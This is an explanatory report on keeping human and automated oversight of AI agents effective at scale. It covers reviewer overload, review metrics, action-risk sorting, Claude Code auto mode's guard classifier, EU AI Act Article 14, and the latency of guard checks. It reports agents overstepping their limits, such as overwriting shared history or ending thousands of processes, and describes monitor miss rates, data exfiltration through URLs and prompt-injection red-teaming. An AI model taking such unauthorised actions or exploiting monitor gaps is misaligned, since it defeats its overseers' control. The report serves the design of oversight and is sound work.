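Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that individual approval stops working once there are enough decisions, however careful or well trained the reviewers are. They call the rate at which decisions arrive G and the rate at which a person can verify them H. Verifying a decision means understanding what it does and how it could go wrong. While G is no greater than H, the person who approves a decision can also understand it. Once G exceeds H by a large enough factor, which they call τ, reviewers have less time per decision than they need to understand it. They then rely on quicker signals, such as a green tick from an automatic test.

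At that point someone still has the authority to approve, but nobody with that authority understands the decision. Romanchuk and Bondar call this a responsibility vacuum, a term Owens, Griffen and Damaraju used in 2025 for poorly assigned responsibility in monitoring healthcare AI. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that extra automatic checks make the problem worse, because reviewers get more check results to rely on but no more time. Better tools or training can raise the volume reviewers can handle, but a growing system will eventually exceed it.

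Romanchuk and Bondar assume that every decision needs its own approval, that nobody is responsible for a whole batch, and that the organisation favours speed. They write that their argument holds without any measurement of τ. That makes it difficult to refute, and an operator can't use it to decide how large a team it needs. Two of the argument's claims can still be compared with the evidence.

Romanchuk and Bondar argue that review fails abruptly, because past a threshold verification "cannot be partially preserved". At the company He and colleagues studied, reviewers seem instead to have rationed their effort. When the load per reviewer doubled, they kept commenting on about as many pull requests as before and approved others without comment. The company may never have reached the threshold, but because nobody knows where the threshold is, the argument fits either outcome. The company also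 broke one of the argument's assumptions by letting many changes through without human review. Automated review did grow as human review shrank, as Romanchuk and Bondar would expect, but the rise in volume could have caused both.

The experiments count against the other claim, that review works when volume is low. Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved 55% of bad requests when shown the short description, although they had only 12 decisions to make. Romanchuk and Bondar could reply that their definition of capacity includes access to the underlying material, so a person who sees only a short description has almost no capacity. But then slowing the agent down, one of their remedies, would not help until the prompt showed the reviewer more.

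An approval produces the same log entry whether the reviewer understood the action or clicked without reading. An operator therefore can't tell from a complete set of approvals whether the reviews protected anything.

### Measuring whether review still works

An operator can compute four of the following five measures from the review software's logs. The fifth requires seeding the queue with errors, as Naito proposes.

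| Measure | How to calculate it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Queue age | Time since each waiting item arrived: median, p95 and oldest | Items get older from week to week |
| Time per item | From opening an item to deciding on it: median, and share of decisions too quick for anyone to have read the item | The share of very quick decisions grows |
| Override rate | Items that reviewers refuse or change, divided by items reviewed | It falls as volume rises, with no change to the agent |
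| Silent approvals | Approvals without a comment, divided by items that people reviewed | The share rises |
| Seeded-error detection | Seeded errors that reviewers stop, divided by seeded errors shown | It falls with workload or late in a session |

Each log measure can look good while review fails. Queue age improves if items stop going to human reviewers, as they did at He and colleagues' company, so an operator should report it next to the share of items that receive human review. Calculating queue age separately for items with a written comment also helps.

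Time per item is a misleading measure of how thorough a review is if it includes waiting. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours as reviewers gained experience, while their comments became fewer and shorter. The longer times alone could be mistaken for more thorough review. An operator can estimate the minimum plausible reading time by timing a few careful people as they review typical items.

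Whether the share of silent approvals appears to rise depends on which pull requests the operator counts. At He and colleagues' company, silent approvals rose from a little over half to about 70% of the pull requests that people reviewed, but stayed at about 50% of all pull requests. A silent approval of a simple change may be sound, so the trend is more informative than the level.

The override rate is the weakest of the four when bad items are rare. Suppose about 19 of the invented retailer's 1,920 daily reviews, or 1%, concern bad actions. A team that catches them all approves 99.0% of items, while one that catches 13.6% of them, like Anthropic's testers, approves 99.9%. The second team refuses about 16 fewer items a day, so if each of its ten reviewers also refused one or two harmless refunds a day, the two teams' override rates would look the same.

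A long run of approvals also doesn't prove that a reviewer was careless. If 1% of items are bad, even a perfect reviewer has a 37% chance of approving 100 in a row (0.99¹⁰⁰). Runs are still a reasonable way to choose what to re-inspect. Yu and colleagues suggest that a second person should inspect them, and that teams should rotate reviewers so that nobody handles too many agent-written changes.

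The operator can measure misses directly with seeded errors, because it knows the right answers. If the retailer seeds 20 a day, reviewing them takes 40 minutes a day at two minutes each. After five days it has 100 results. If reviewers stopped 80 of those errors, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points at 95% confidence, compared with about 18 points for a single day's 20 results. Each of the ten reviewers sees only about ten seeded errors a week, so judging one person's performance takes a couple of months.

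Seeded items must be safe if someone approves them. Anthropic changed only the text of the prompt, and an operator can do the same or have the software discard the action after the decision. Seeded items should also resemble the errors that matter. If every seeded refund has an absurd amount, reviewers will score well but may still miss a plausible refund to the wrong customer. Seeded items should also be rare. If real bad actions make up one item in a thousand and seeded ones one in a hundred, reviewers see bad items about eleven times as often and will probably be more alert, so the measured detection rate is likely to be too high.

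Recording how many items the reviewer had handled before each seeded error can show whether detection falls as a session goes on. If it falls after 50 items, as it did among Anthropic's testers, the operator can shorten sessions or rotate people at that point. Plotting detection against daily workload also gives an estimate of the limit that Romanchuk and Bondar did not measure.

Some teams will find that their reviewers approve almost everything by reflex. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), proposes sorting agents into tiers by how much they do on their own. An agent would belong in the tier where a person approves every material action only if the logs show signs of real scrutiny, such as time taken, edits and refusals. If the logs show reflexive approval, the agent would move to the next tier, for agents that handle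 whole tasks and ask for help only when they are uncertain or meet a defined hazard. At the retailer, refunds that people approve by reflex would then need the same spending limits and automatic checks as refunds that nobody approves.

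## Choosing which actions a person must see

The invented retailer's ten reviewers can check about 1,900 actions a day, but its agent takes 200,000, so the operator has to decide which 1% or so a person should see. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which deny rules first block some actions unconditionally, allow rules then let low-risk actions through, and whatever remains goes to a person. At the retailer's volume, the remainder would still be more than the reviewers could check, so an automatic check has to handle most of it.

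### Sorting by reversibility, reach and novelty

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) ranks reversibility as the most important criterion for automating an action, because an error that someone can undo does no lasting harm. Hsu and colleagues similarly grade twelve classes of action for financial firms. These range from reading data, through writing internal notes and messaging customers, to moving money and changing access rights.

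It is easy to overestimate how much a company can undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for an exact undo:

- someone has recorded the earlier state in full;
- whoever is responsible for the action can restore that state without another person's help;
- nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

A refund fails the second condition because the retailer can't take the money back from the customer's account. An email that contains another customer's address fails the third, even if the retailer deletes its own copy. Waghmare and Sufi place actions on a five-step scale, from calls that change nothing to disclosures, and their software puts any call it doesn't recognise in the worst class.

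Reach is the number of people or records, or the amount of money, that one action can affect. It often depends on a tool's arguments rather than its name, because the same tool may send a voucher to one customer or to the whole mailing list. Rules that relax control should therefore cover only narrow forms of an action that the operator knows to be safe. Waghmare and Sufi give the example of database commands that begin with SELECT, which normally only read data, though some call functions that change it.

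The operator has no record of how the agent handles a new tool, a new kind of recipient or an unusually large amount, so it can hold such actions for a person to review at first and relax the rule later. Even after 300 uses without an error, the operator can conclude only that the error rate is probably below 1%.

For the retailer, the sorting might look like this:

| Action | Can the retailer undo it? | Route |
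|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Nothing to undo | Allow |
| Add a note to a customer's file | Yes, from the file's history | Allow, review afterwards |
| Change the address on an unpacked order | Yes, until the parcel leaves | Automatic check, review afterwards |
| Make a small refund to the original card | No, but the loss is small | Automatic check with a spending limit |
| Make a large refund, or one to a new account | No | Hold for a person |
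| Email 5,000 customers | No | Hold for a person |
| Use a tool added this week to change a record | Not yet known | Hold for a person |
| Send the customer database outside the company | No | Always refuse |

Sorting actions one at a time can miss harmful combinations. Reading a customer's record is harmless and so is fetching a web page, but an agent can leak the record by putting it into the page's address. Once an agent has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore assigns the worst class to any call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed 29 recorded runs in which an attack had succeeded. Their software would have held the harmful action in all 29, while a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes would have held it in 18. The other 11 would have been held only because the software treats fetching a web page as a possible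 leak. The extra protection added only nine approval requests over 1,209 harmless runs.

Both rules often required approval, however. In those harmless runs, Waghmare and Sufi's software would have requested it for about 22% of the agent's calls. At that rate the retailer would hold about 43,000 actions a day, which would take 1,450 hours to review at two minutes each. An operator with that many actions can't send every irreversible one to a person, so it has to rely largely on limits on reach to decide which ones to send. That is why small refunds go to an automatic check in the table.

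The labels also depend on who assigns them. When Sufi rated 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, only 75 ratings matched the draft list and 67 were stricter. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change or who could reverse it, so an operator should write down the reason for each label.

### Before, afterwards or by sample

Review before an action stops the run until somebody answers, so it suits irreversible actions that are rare enough for reviewers to examine properly.

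Reviewing actions afterwards keeps nobody waiting and lets a reviewer look at twenty related changes together. But it works only while the actions can still be undone, which may not be long. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased what someone else had written since. If the retailer's warehouse packs parcels every two hours, a daily review of address changes comes too late.

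Random sampling estimates how often the allow rules and automatic checks let bad actions through, which a log of blocked actions can't show. If a reviewer spends 33 hours inspecting 1,000 randomly chosen approvals and finds nothing wrong, the true rate of bad approvals is probably below 0.3%. At 200,000 actions a day, that could still mean up to 600 bad ones. Sampling can therefore expose a rule that is badly wrong, but it will usually miss a rare disaster.

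### How Claude Code's auto mode does it

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* documents a working system of this kind, with error rates. Auto mode lets the company's coding agent act without asking the user each time. It sorts actions in three steps:

1. An allowlist lets through tools that can't change anything, such as file search, along with actions that match the user's own narrow rules. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.
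2. Edits to files inside the project folder go ahead, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier is a guard model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that it can't sway the classifier toward approval. It also removes the results of tool calls, where an attacker could have planted instructions. But the classifier then can't determine whether the agent found a job number in a database or made it up.

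The classifier is a two-stage cascade. The first stage gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage examines the same material again and reasons at length before deciding.

| | Harmless actions wrongly stopped (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
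| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage receives only the actions that the first has flagged, so it can release an action but can't stop one that the first stage let through. It can therefore reduce false blocks, but it adds a miss whenever it releases an action that was flagged correctly. Judging by the figures, it releases about 95% of the actions flagged by mistake and about 11% of those flagged correctly. Anthropic accepted the extra misses because users who are constantly interrupted tend to switch the protection off.

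In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request), and the agent overwrites the project's shared history. The request is related to the action but doesn't authorise it. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but none of the changes did more good than harm.

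The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, about nine of them misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Such cases are rare because the agent has to attempt something dangerous during real work before anyone can record it. The figure is also uncertain because Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, which leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in these tests, and Anthropic now uses Claude Sonnet 5 by default.

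### What this would mean for the retailer

If the same rates held for the retailer's 200,000 daily actions, and nearly all of those were harmless, the first stage would flag 17,000 a day and the full pipeline would block 800. At two minutes per block, handling them would take about 27 hours of work a day, or about 4 reviewers at 80% utilisation. Reviewing all 200,000 actions at the same pace would take about 1,040 reviewers.

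Four reviewers are enough only if the blocks arrive while they are at work. To answer around the clock, the retailer would need two people on each of three shifts, because one person would receive 67 minutes of work every hour. The error rates also come from programmers at Anthropic, and they may differ in customer service. In the calculation, every action goes to the classifier. If allow rules handled half of the actions instead and the error rates held for the rest, there would be only 400 blocks.

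The second stage also clears some overreaching actions that the first stage flagged. Suppose the agent attempts 100 such actions a day. The first stage alone would miss about 7 of them, and the full pipeline would miss about 17. The retailer could have people review the other ten by sending them every first-stage flag, but that would take about 570 hours a day, or 89 reviewers. That is 540 more hours a day than the full pipeline needs, and the reviewers might still approve the ten actions.

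A cheaper option is for people to review a sample of the roughly 16,200 actions a day that the first stage flags and the second releases. Under the same assumption, bad actions are more than fifteen times as common in this group as among the actions the first stage passes. Still, only about one in 1,600 is bad, so a useful sample takes weeks to collect.

Auto mode sends most blocks back to the agent instead of to a person. The agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer way rather than work around the block, so a false block usually leads to one retry. A system that stopped at every false block would be tiresome to use for long runs. At a false-block rate of 0.4% per action, about 8% of 20-action runs would contain at least one.

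Auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, and the user gets approval prompts again. If false blocks were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 16 million tries, so such a series usually has a systematic cause. Anthropic's documentation lists missing information about the user's systems as the usual one, but the agent may also be trying to do something it shouldn't.

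Anthropic originally ended a run that reached the limit when no user was present to prompt. In the current version, the blocked action still doesn't happen, but the agent keeps working. This prevents a false alarm from ending a long job, but it also removes a natural point for someone to notice a persistent problem. A company that runs agents unattended should have the harness alert a member of staff when a run reaches the limit.

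### When to keep a person

The best argument for human review is that some of the necessary information exists only in someone's head, so more computing power can't supply it. Auto mode's typical miss concerns what the user meant, which the user knows. A warehouse manager may likewise know that a batch of orders that looks like a mistake is part of a planned promotion.

Reviewing high-stakes actions also takes little time when there are few of them. If the retailer's agent proposes 40 large refunds a day, spending ten minutes on each takes less than seven hours. The reviewer has time to read the history, which helped volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment catch more bad requests. If ten-minute reviews prevent one large loss a month, they may well save more than they cost.

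Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves, and it describes the 17% miss rate as arguably a step backwards for anyone who already reviews every action carefully. Users can add "ask" rules that force a prompt for chosen commands even in auto mode, while keeping automatic approval elsewhere.

The way people review in practice supports automatic approval. Anthropic's testers stopped far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did. The classifier misses 17% of overreaching actions, but many users avoid prompts altogether and would otherwise have no check at all. In one of Anthropic's own sessions, the classifier stopped the agent from ending processes on about 2,000 machine units and deleting hundreds of processors' worth of training jobs, which a tired user might have approved with one key press.

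Improvements to a classifier also reach every user at once, whereas a company has to train reviewers one by one. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into real coding sessions, and then strengthened the classifier. On a second set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

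In another commissioned test, the outside evaluator Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models in auto mode with planted instructions, and none succeeded. But fewer than one attempt in a thousand succeeded against the models without auto mode, so the test gives little evidence of how well the classifier works.

On this evidence, an operator should automate most approvals and have a person review only the few actions with large and permanent effects. That person must know the case, since an uninformed reviewer adds little to the classifier.

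### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The law limits this choice for some systems. The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk (European Commission, *Article 14*). That class would include an agent that screens job applicants, but probably not the retailer's agent.

Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and its context. The people in charge must be able to:

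- understand the system's abilities and limits and monitor how it works;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it "in any particular situation";
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state.

Nothing in this list requires a person to approve every action, except in remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some uses in policing and border control are exempt from that rule. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads the article as requiring that a person be able to override the system, not that one be present. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) adds that a person who approves decisions without examining them provides no meaningful oversight, and that a monitor who can intervene may protect people better. A company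 whose staff reflexively approve every action could therefore still fail to meet the standard.

A classifier can't satisfy Article 14 alone, because the overseers must be natural persons. It can be one of the measures they use to oversee the system, since the article allows providers to build such measures in. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that oversight people set up in advance is compatible with the article, but only as one layer among several. Article 26 also requires the company that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence.

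The power to override or reverse an output is the hardest part of Article 14 to meet with a classifier. If an agent sends a rejection letter a second after the classifier clears it, an overseer has no time to stop the letter and cannot unsend it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises Article 14 for assuming that people can follow an agent in real time and halt or reverse what it does. The simplest way to make that assumption true for irreversible, high-stakes actions is to hold them until a person has reviewed them.

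*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) interprets the article more strictly, as requiring a decision about the form of oversight in each instance, and says no existing software for controlling agents meets that requirement. But the article asks for proportionate measures, and its wording doesn't clearly require a separate decision each time. The EDPS (2026), the EU's data protection supervisor, also accepts lighter oversight of automated decisions when the risk is lower and expects more formal, fail-safe processes when it is high.

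Adding a reviewer doesn't free a company from these duties. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) treat human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk. A high-risk system must have human oversight to comply.

### When nobody answers in time

Every action held for review needs a deadline, and the software should refuse the action if no one has responded by then. The lack of a response doesn't mean that anyone looked at the request. Requests also tend to expire when the queue is overloaded or when reviewers put off a puzzling case, so automatic approval would remove the protection when it is most needed. An attacker could also easily exploit automatic approval by flooding the queue and waiting.

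Claude Code follows this principle. If the classifier returns no verdict, for example because a connection failed, the software denies the action. In a mode for unattended work, it denies every action that would otherwise prompt the user.

An approval can also become outdated after a reviewer gives it. Suppose a reviewer approves a refund at noon, the customer receives a replacement at one, and the agent pays the refund at two. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) describes software that ties each approval to one exact action, allows it to be used only once, and makes it expire after a short time. If the action has changed, or the approval has expired or already been used, the software denies the action or asks for a new review. Approval for a refund of 40 doesn't cover a smaller refund of 30. Wang also points out that an expiry time can't guarantee that the facts are still current. The retailer's software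 should therefore check the order's status again just before it pays.

The deadline should be longer than the usual wait for a reviewer and shorter than the time in which the facts are likely to change. At the retailer, 95% of held items wait less than about two minutes in the ten-person queue. If the warehouse packs an order within two hours, a one-hour limit on cancellation requests leaves staff time to phone the warehouse. When a request passes its deadline, the software should tell the customer what has happened and log the request as expired rather than refused. A rising number of expired requests means the team is too small or the rules hold too many items.

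A bank has to accept or decline a card payment within milliseconds, too quickly for a person to review it, and declining can itself be harmful. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs. If there is too little time for a person to approve each action, the operator must either automate the action or not let the system take it. A bank that automates payment decisions should set spending limits and test the automatic rules beforehand.

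## How much delay output checks add

An automatic check can take a fifth of a millisecond or ten seconds, depending on how it works. Some checks can run while the model is still writing, so the customer notices less of the delay. An agent repeats the check for every action, so a delay too short to notice once can add up to a long wait over a run.

### Kinds of check

The fastest method is pattern matching. The operator writes rules, such as "refuse any command that deletes a database table", and ordinary software compares each output or tool call with them. The check doesn't use a language model, so it takes well under a millisecond. *AgentWall* (2026), which applies such rules to agents on a user's own computer, measured 0.2 milliseconds on average. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) measured about the same for a text-pattern search over an agent's prompt. But rules are imprecise, and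 in one of AgentWall's few tests the software blocked the deletion of a temporary test folder when it should have asked the user.

A single-pass guard model processes the text once and immediately outputs a score or a single word. The guard in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) outputs one token, allow or block, so it spends nearly all its time processing the input. The software stores the guard's fixed instructions in processed form, so each check processes only the new request or answer. The median check time stayed between 19 and 25 milliseconds at loads of 5 to 50 requests a second, all more than double the invented retailer's average of 2.3 actions a second.

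A reasoning guard writes out an analysis before giving its verdict. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) compared a reasoning guard with one that doesn't reason, using the same 500 prompts and a single Nvidia H100 processor. The average time was 67 milliseconds without reasoning and 664 milliseconds with it.

An operator can also use a general-purpose language model as the judge, which avoids training a guard but is usually slower. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) used a Qwen model on two graphics cards, and *Parallax* (2026) called Claude Haiku 4.5 over the internet. The slowest designs give a general model several jobs. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guards for robots. Specialised guard models took 0.12 to 0.60 seconds per task, while designs in which general models interpreted the rules, debated each instruction or examined every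 movement took 7.6 to 22.8 seconds.

| Kind of check | Source | Time per check | Conditions | 20 checks in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | *AgentWall* | 0.2 ms (average) | A Mac, a handful of test calls | 4 ms |
| Single-pass guard | *Persona Guardrail* | 19–25 ms (median) | One AI processor, at most 4,096 tokens of text, no network time | 0.4–0.5 s |
| Reasoning guard | *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* | 664 ms (average) | One Nvidia H100, 500 test prompts | 13 s |
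| General model as judge | *Agent-Sentry* | 1.2 s (average) | Two Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 cards | 24 s |
| General model as judge | *Parallax* | 2.1 s (median) | Claude Haiku 4.5 over the internet | 42 s |

The measurements come from different machines and texts, so only large differences between rows are meaningful. A poor setup can also affect delay more than the choice of method does. The small classifier in *Parallax* is of a type that normally takes 10 to 50 milliseconds, but it took 1.9 seconds, mostly because of start-up work in the software that ran it. Operators should therefore time each check in their own systems, including network delay.

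### Why reasoning takes so long

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) explains the difference by counting passes through the model. A language model can read a whole text in one pass, but it writes only one token per pass, because each token depends on the ones before it. A guard that writes c tokens of reasoning and then a verdict therefore needs c + 1 passes, which must run in order even if a second processor is available. Na's guard, ResponseGuard, reads the request, the answer and any image in one pass and converts the result into a probability of harm without writing any tokens.

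If C(n) is the computation in one pass over n tokens of request and answer, the reasoning guard needs more than the single-pass guard by a factor of

(c + 1) × C(n + c) / C(n)

This factor is at least c + 1, since the text gets longer as the guard writes. The reasoning guard that Na tested wrote about 238 tokens per verdict, so c is about 238 and the formula gives a factor of at least 239. The measured times on an Nvidia RTX A6000 card were 10.12 seconds and 67.6 milliseconds, a factor of 150. The measured factor is lower because models store their earlier calculations, so each new token takes less time than a full pass.

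Ten seconds is slow even for a reasoning guard. The guard in *StepGuard* wrote 195.5 tokens per call in 0.6 seconds, or about 3 milliseconds per token, compared with 43 milliseconds per token in Na's test. Faster hardware and serving software probably explain most of the difference. On either system, though, doubling the amount of reasoning roughly doubles the delay.

It is less clear whether the reasoning improves the verdict. Na scored both guards with F1, a measure out of 100 that combines how much harm a guard catches with what share of its alarms are correct. ResponseGuard scored 77.3 on harmful answers and 75.9 on harmful requests, and the reasoning guard scored 76.6 and 78.7. The two guards are built on different models, so these scores don't isolate the effect of reasoning. When Na made the reasoning guard write its analysis again, its verdict on text changed in only 2.5% of cases,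 which suggests that the written reasoning had little influence on the verdict. Na suggests using a reasoning guard only for requests whose intent is unclear, and a single-pass guard for every answer.

Operators can reduce the delay from a guard's reasoning by limiting its length. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* cites a result by Sreedhar and colleagues in which unrestricted reasoning added 171% to a guard's time, while a single sentence of reasoning added 35%. Operators can also use a guard that does its intermediate steps as internal calculations instead of writing them out. The guard in *RealGuard* (2026) works this way and took 57 milliseconds, while a reasoning guard of the same size took 792 milliseconds and scored slightly lower on harmful requests.

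In *Protect* (2025), the guard gives its verdict before it writes the explanation. The software acts on the verdict at once and stores the explanation for later audit. This removes the wait for the explanation, but then writing the explanation can't improve the verdict.

### Four ways to time the check of an answer

The retailer's final answer has 160 tokens and takes 3.2 seconds to write. The retailer can check it at four different times:

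- Hold the whole answer. The model finishes, the guard checks the complete text, and the customer then sees all of it.
- Pause at each sentence. The model stops after every sentence and continues once the guard has passed it.
- Check during the next sentence. The model keeps writing into a hidden buffer while the guard checks the sentence before. The customer sees each sentence as soon as it passes.
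- Check after delivery. The customer sees the text as the model writes it, and the guard checks the complete answer afterwards.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, give formulas for the first three. N is the number of tokens in the answer, v the model's speed in tokens per second, M the number of sentences, and D the time for one check. Writing the answer takes N/v. When the guard works during the next sentence, it causes an extra wait only if it takes longer than the model needs to write that sentence. This extra wait is

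Δ = max(0, D − N/(M × v))

The paper's guard model, SentGuard, took 36 milliseconds per check on average, and the average answer in the paper had 160 tokens in 16 sentences. At the retailer's 50 tokens a second, a sentence of that length takes 200 milliseconds to write, which is longer than the check takes, so Δ is zero.

| Arrangement | Time until the answer is complete | At the retailer | Customer first sees text |
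|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer | N/v + D | 3.24 s | 3.24 s |
| Pause at each sentence | N/v + M × D | 3.78 s | 0.24 s |
| Check during the next sentence | N/v + (M − 1) × Δ + D | 3.24 s | 0.24 s |
| Check after delivery | N/v | 3.20 s | 0.02 s |

All times start when the model begins to write. Pausing for each check adds 16 delays of 36 milliseconds, or 0.58 seconds in total. If each sentence is checked while the model writes the next one, only the last check adds delay. The full answer then appears as early as it would if the retailer held it all back for checking, but the customer can start reading after a quarter of a second instead of more than three seconds. For most chat services, this makes it the best of the three arrangements that check text before showing it.

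These sentences are short because SentGuard's software also splits the text at commas. If the same answer had eight sentences of 20 tokens, the customer would first see text after 0.44 seconds, but pausing would add only 0.29 seconds in total. Longer sentences also give the guard more context for each check.

With a slow guard, checking sentence by sentence takes much longer than holding the whole answer for one check. If each check took 0.6 seconds, holding the whole answer would take 3.8 seconds. Checking each sentence while the model writes the next would take 3.2 + 15 × 0.4 + 0.6 = 9.8 seconds, and pausing the model during each check would take 12.8 seconds. With either sentence-by-sentence method, the customer would still see the first sentence after 0.8 seconds. If the guard worked while the model wrote the next sentence, the rest would follow at about 17 tokens a second, which is a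 third of the model's speed but still faster than most people read. With the ten-second guard that Na tested, checking sentence by sentence would take 162 seconds. At the retailer's speed, a guard has to finish each check within 0.2 seconds to avoid delaying the next sentence.

Yu and colleagues calculated SentGuard's delays by replaying stored answers, without a live service, and used the same average time for every check. Real checks vary in how long they take, and a live service would also have network delays. At 320 tokens a second, their formula gives an added delay of 107 milliseconds, but they report 102.5, a difference too small to affect the comparison.

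Checking an answer after delivery adds no delay, but it can't stop the customer from reading a bad one. It still lets the operator correct the answer, contact the customer or find a fault that affects many conversations. That may be enough if the worst likely outcome is a rude or unhelpful answer. If the agent could reveal another customer's address, the check has to happen before delivery.

Checking each sentence before release can still let harmful text reach the customer, because a sentence can look harmless until the next one completes its meaning. Across five test sets, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of harmful answers within their first two sentences. If it flags an answer at the second sentence, the customer has already read the first. Na's ResponseGuard stopped 95% of harmful answers before they finished and withheld 88% of the harmful text, but at the same setting it also interrupted 28.5%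 of harmless answers.

### Checking every token

A guard can also check each token before the customer sees it. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a small add-on, a kind of probe, that reads the main model's internal activations. This avoids running a second large model over the text, but the operator needs access to the main model's internals, which companies that sell models over the internet don't usually give.

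Wei and colleagues ran the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on one Nvidia A800 card with prompts of 1,000 tokens and answers of 1,024. The checks added 2.3 milliseconds per token. A full request took 21.71 seconds instead of 19.32, an increase of 12%, and the first token arrived after 127 milliseconds instead of 104. The added time per token hardly changed for prompts between 128 and 2,048 tokens. The software did not run the checks in parallel with text generation, so a better-optimised version might add less delay.

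Without the checks, that model generated about 53 tokens a second, close to the speed assumed for the retailer. On a 160-token answer, the checks would add about 0.4 seconds, roughly ten times the delay SentGuard adds when it checks each sentence while the next is being generated. However, the customer sees the beginning of the answer sooner because the text appears one token at a time.

Even a check on every token can catch harmful output too late. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, a user asked for jokes about someone's weight in polite language. The guard's risk score rose as the jokes accumulated and passed the limit at token 105. The software withheld that token and everything after it, including six more jokes, but the user had already read the first four.

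### What escapes when the guard falls behind

Some services show each token immediately and run the guard alongside, ready to cut the answer off. The customer then never waits for the guard, but a slow guard lets text escape. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, measure this risk with the ratio

ρ = guard time per decision / model time per token

Let ρ be the time a guard takes to check a token divided by the time the model takes to produce one. If ρ is below 1, the guard reaches its verdict on a token before the next one appears. If ρ is above 1, the researchers estimate that the customer sees ρ − 1 further tokens, rounded up, before the answer stops. They timed seven guards on Nvidia H100 processors, starting from a text of 1,024 tokens and averaging over the next 1,024. The guards took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision.

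| Main model | Time per token | ρ across the seven guards |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 9.8 ms | 0.243–0.969 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 99.2 ms | 0.024–0.096 |

All seven guards kept up with the main models, but the slowest had a margin of only 3% with the smaller model. An operator who switches to a faster main model can therefore lose protection even if the guard stays the same.

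The estimate assumes an average pace and leaves out the backlog that builds when ρ stays above 1. Suppose the retailer showed tokens immediately and used a guard that took 36 milliseconds per token. The model writes a token every 20 milliseconds, so ρ is 1.8, and the formula predicts one extra token. But if the guard checks the tokens in order, it falls another 16 milliseconds behind with each one. It would finish checking token 50 after 1.82 seconds, when the customer could already see 91 tokens, 41 more than the guard had checked.

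The retailer could avoid the backlog by having the guard skip to the newest token after each check and read the whole answer up to that point. Harmful text would then wait for at most the check in progress and its own check, a total of 72 milliseconds, during which three more tokens would appear. If the software instead held each token until the guard had passed it, users would see no unchecked text, but the answer would take 5.8 seconds instead of 3.2.

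A guard that checks text as fast as the model writes it can still detect harm late. To detect harm earlier, Kavumba and colleagues trained their guard, StreamGuard, to predict how harmful the rest of an answer is likely to be. For each unfinished answer in the training data, four language models wrote 16 possible continuations, and another guard scored how harmful each one was. StreamGuard learned to predict the average score, so it can react when an answer's opening suggests that dangerous instructions will follow, before they appear.

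Of 813 harmful answers, the largest version of the guard flagged 92.6% by the end of the sentence in which the harm began, flagged 2.5% later and missed 4.9%. It flagged an answer only after two unsafe verdicts in a row, which reduces false alarms but lets at least one more token through. With a guard this fast, how much harmful text gets through depends more on how early it detects the harm than on its computing time.

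### How delay builds up in agents

An agent usually has to wait for one action to be checked before it can take the next. If the retailer's agent waits half a second for each of its 20 actions, the checks add 10 seconds to every run. That is three times as long as it takes to write the final answer, so the retailer will cut more delay by speeding up the action checks than by finding a better way to check the answer.

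How much the added delay matters depends partly on the agent's own speed. *CORA* (2026) tested a guard on an agent that operates a mobile phone. Each step took 20.5 seconds without the guard and 21.4 seconds with it, a difference few users would notice. Steps where the guard intervened took 34.1 seconds, because a second model had to work out what was wrong.

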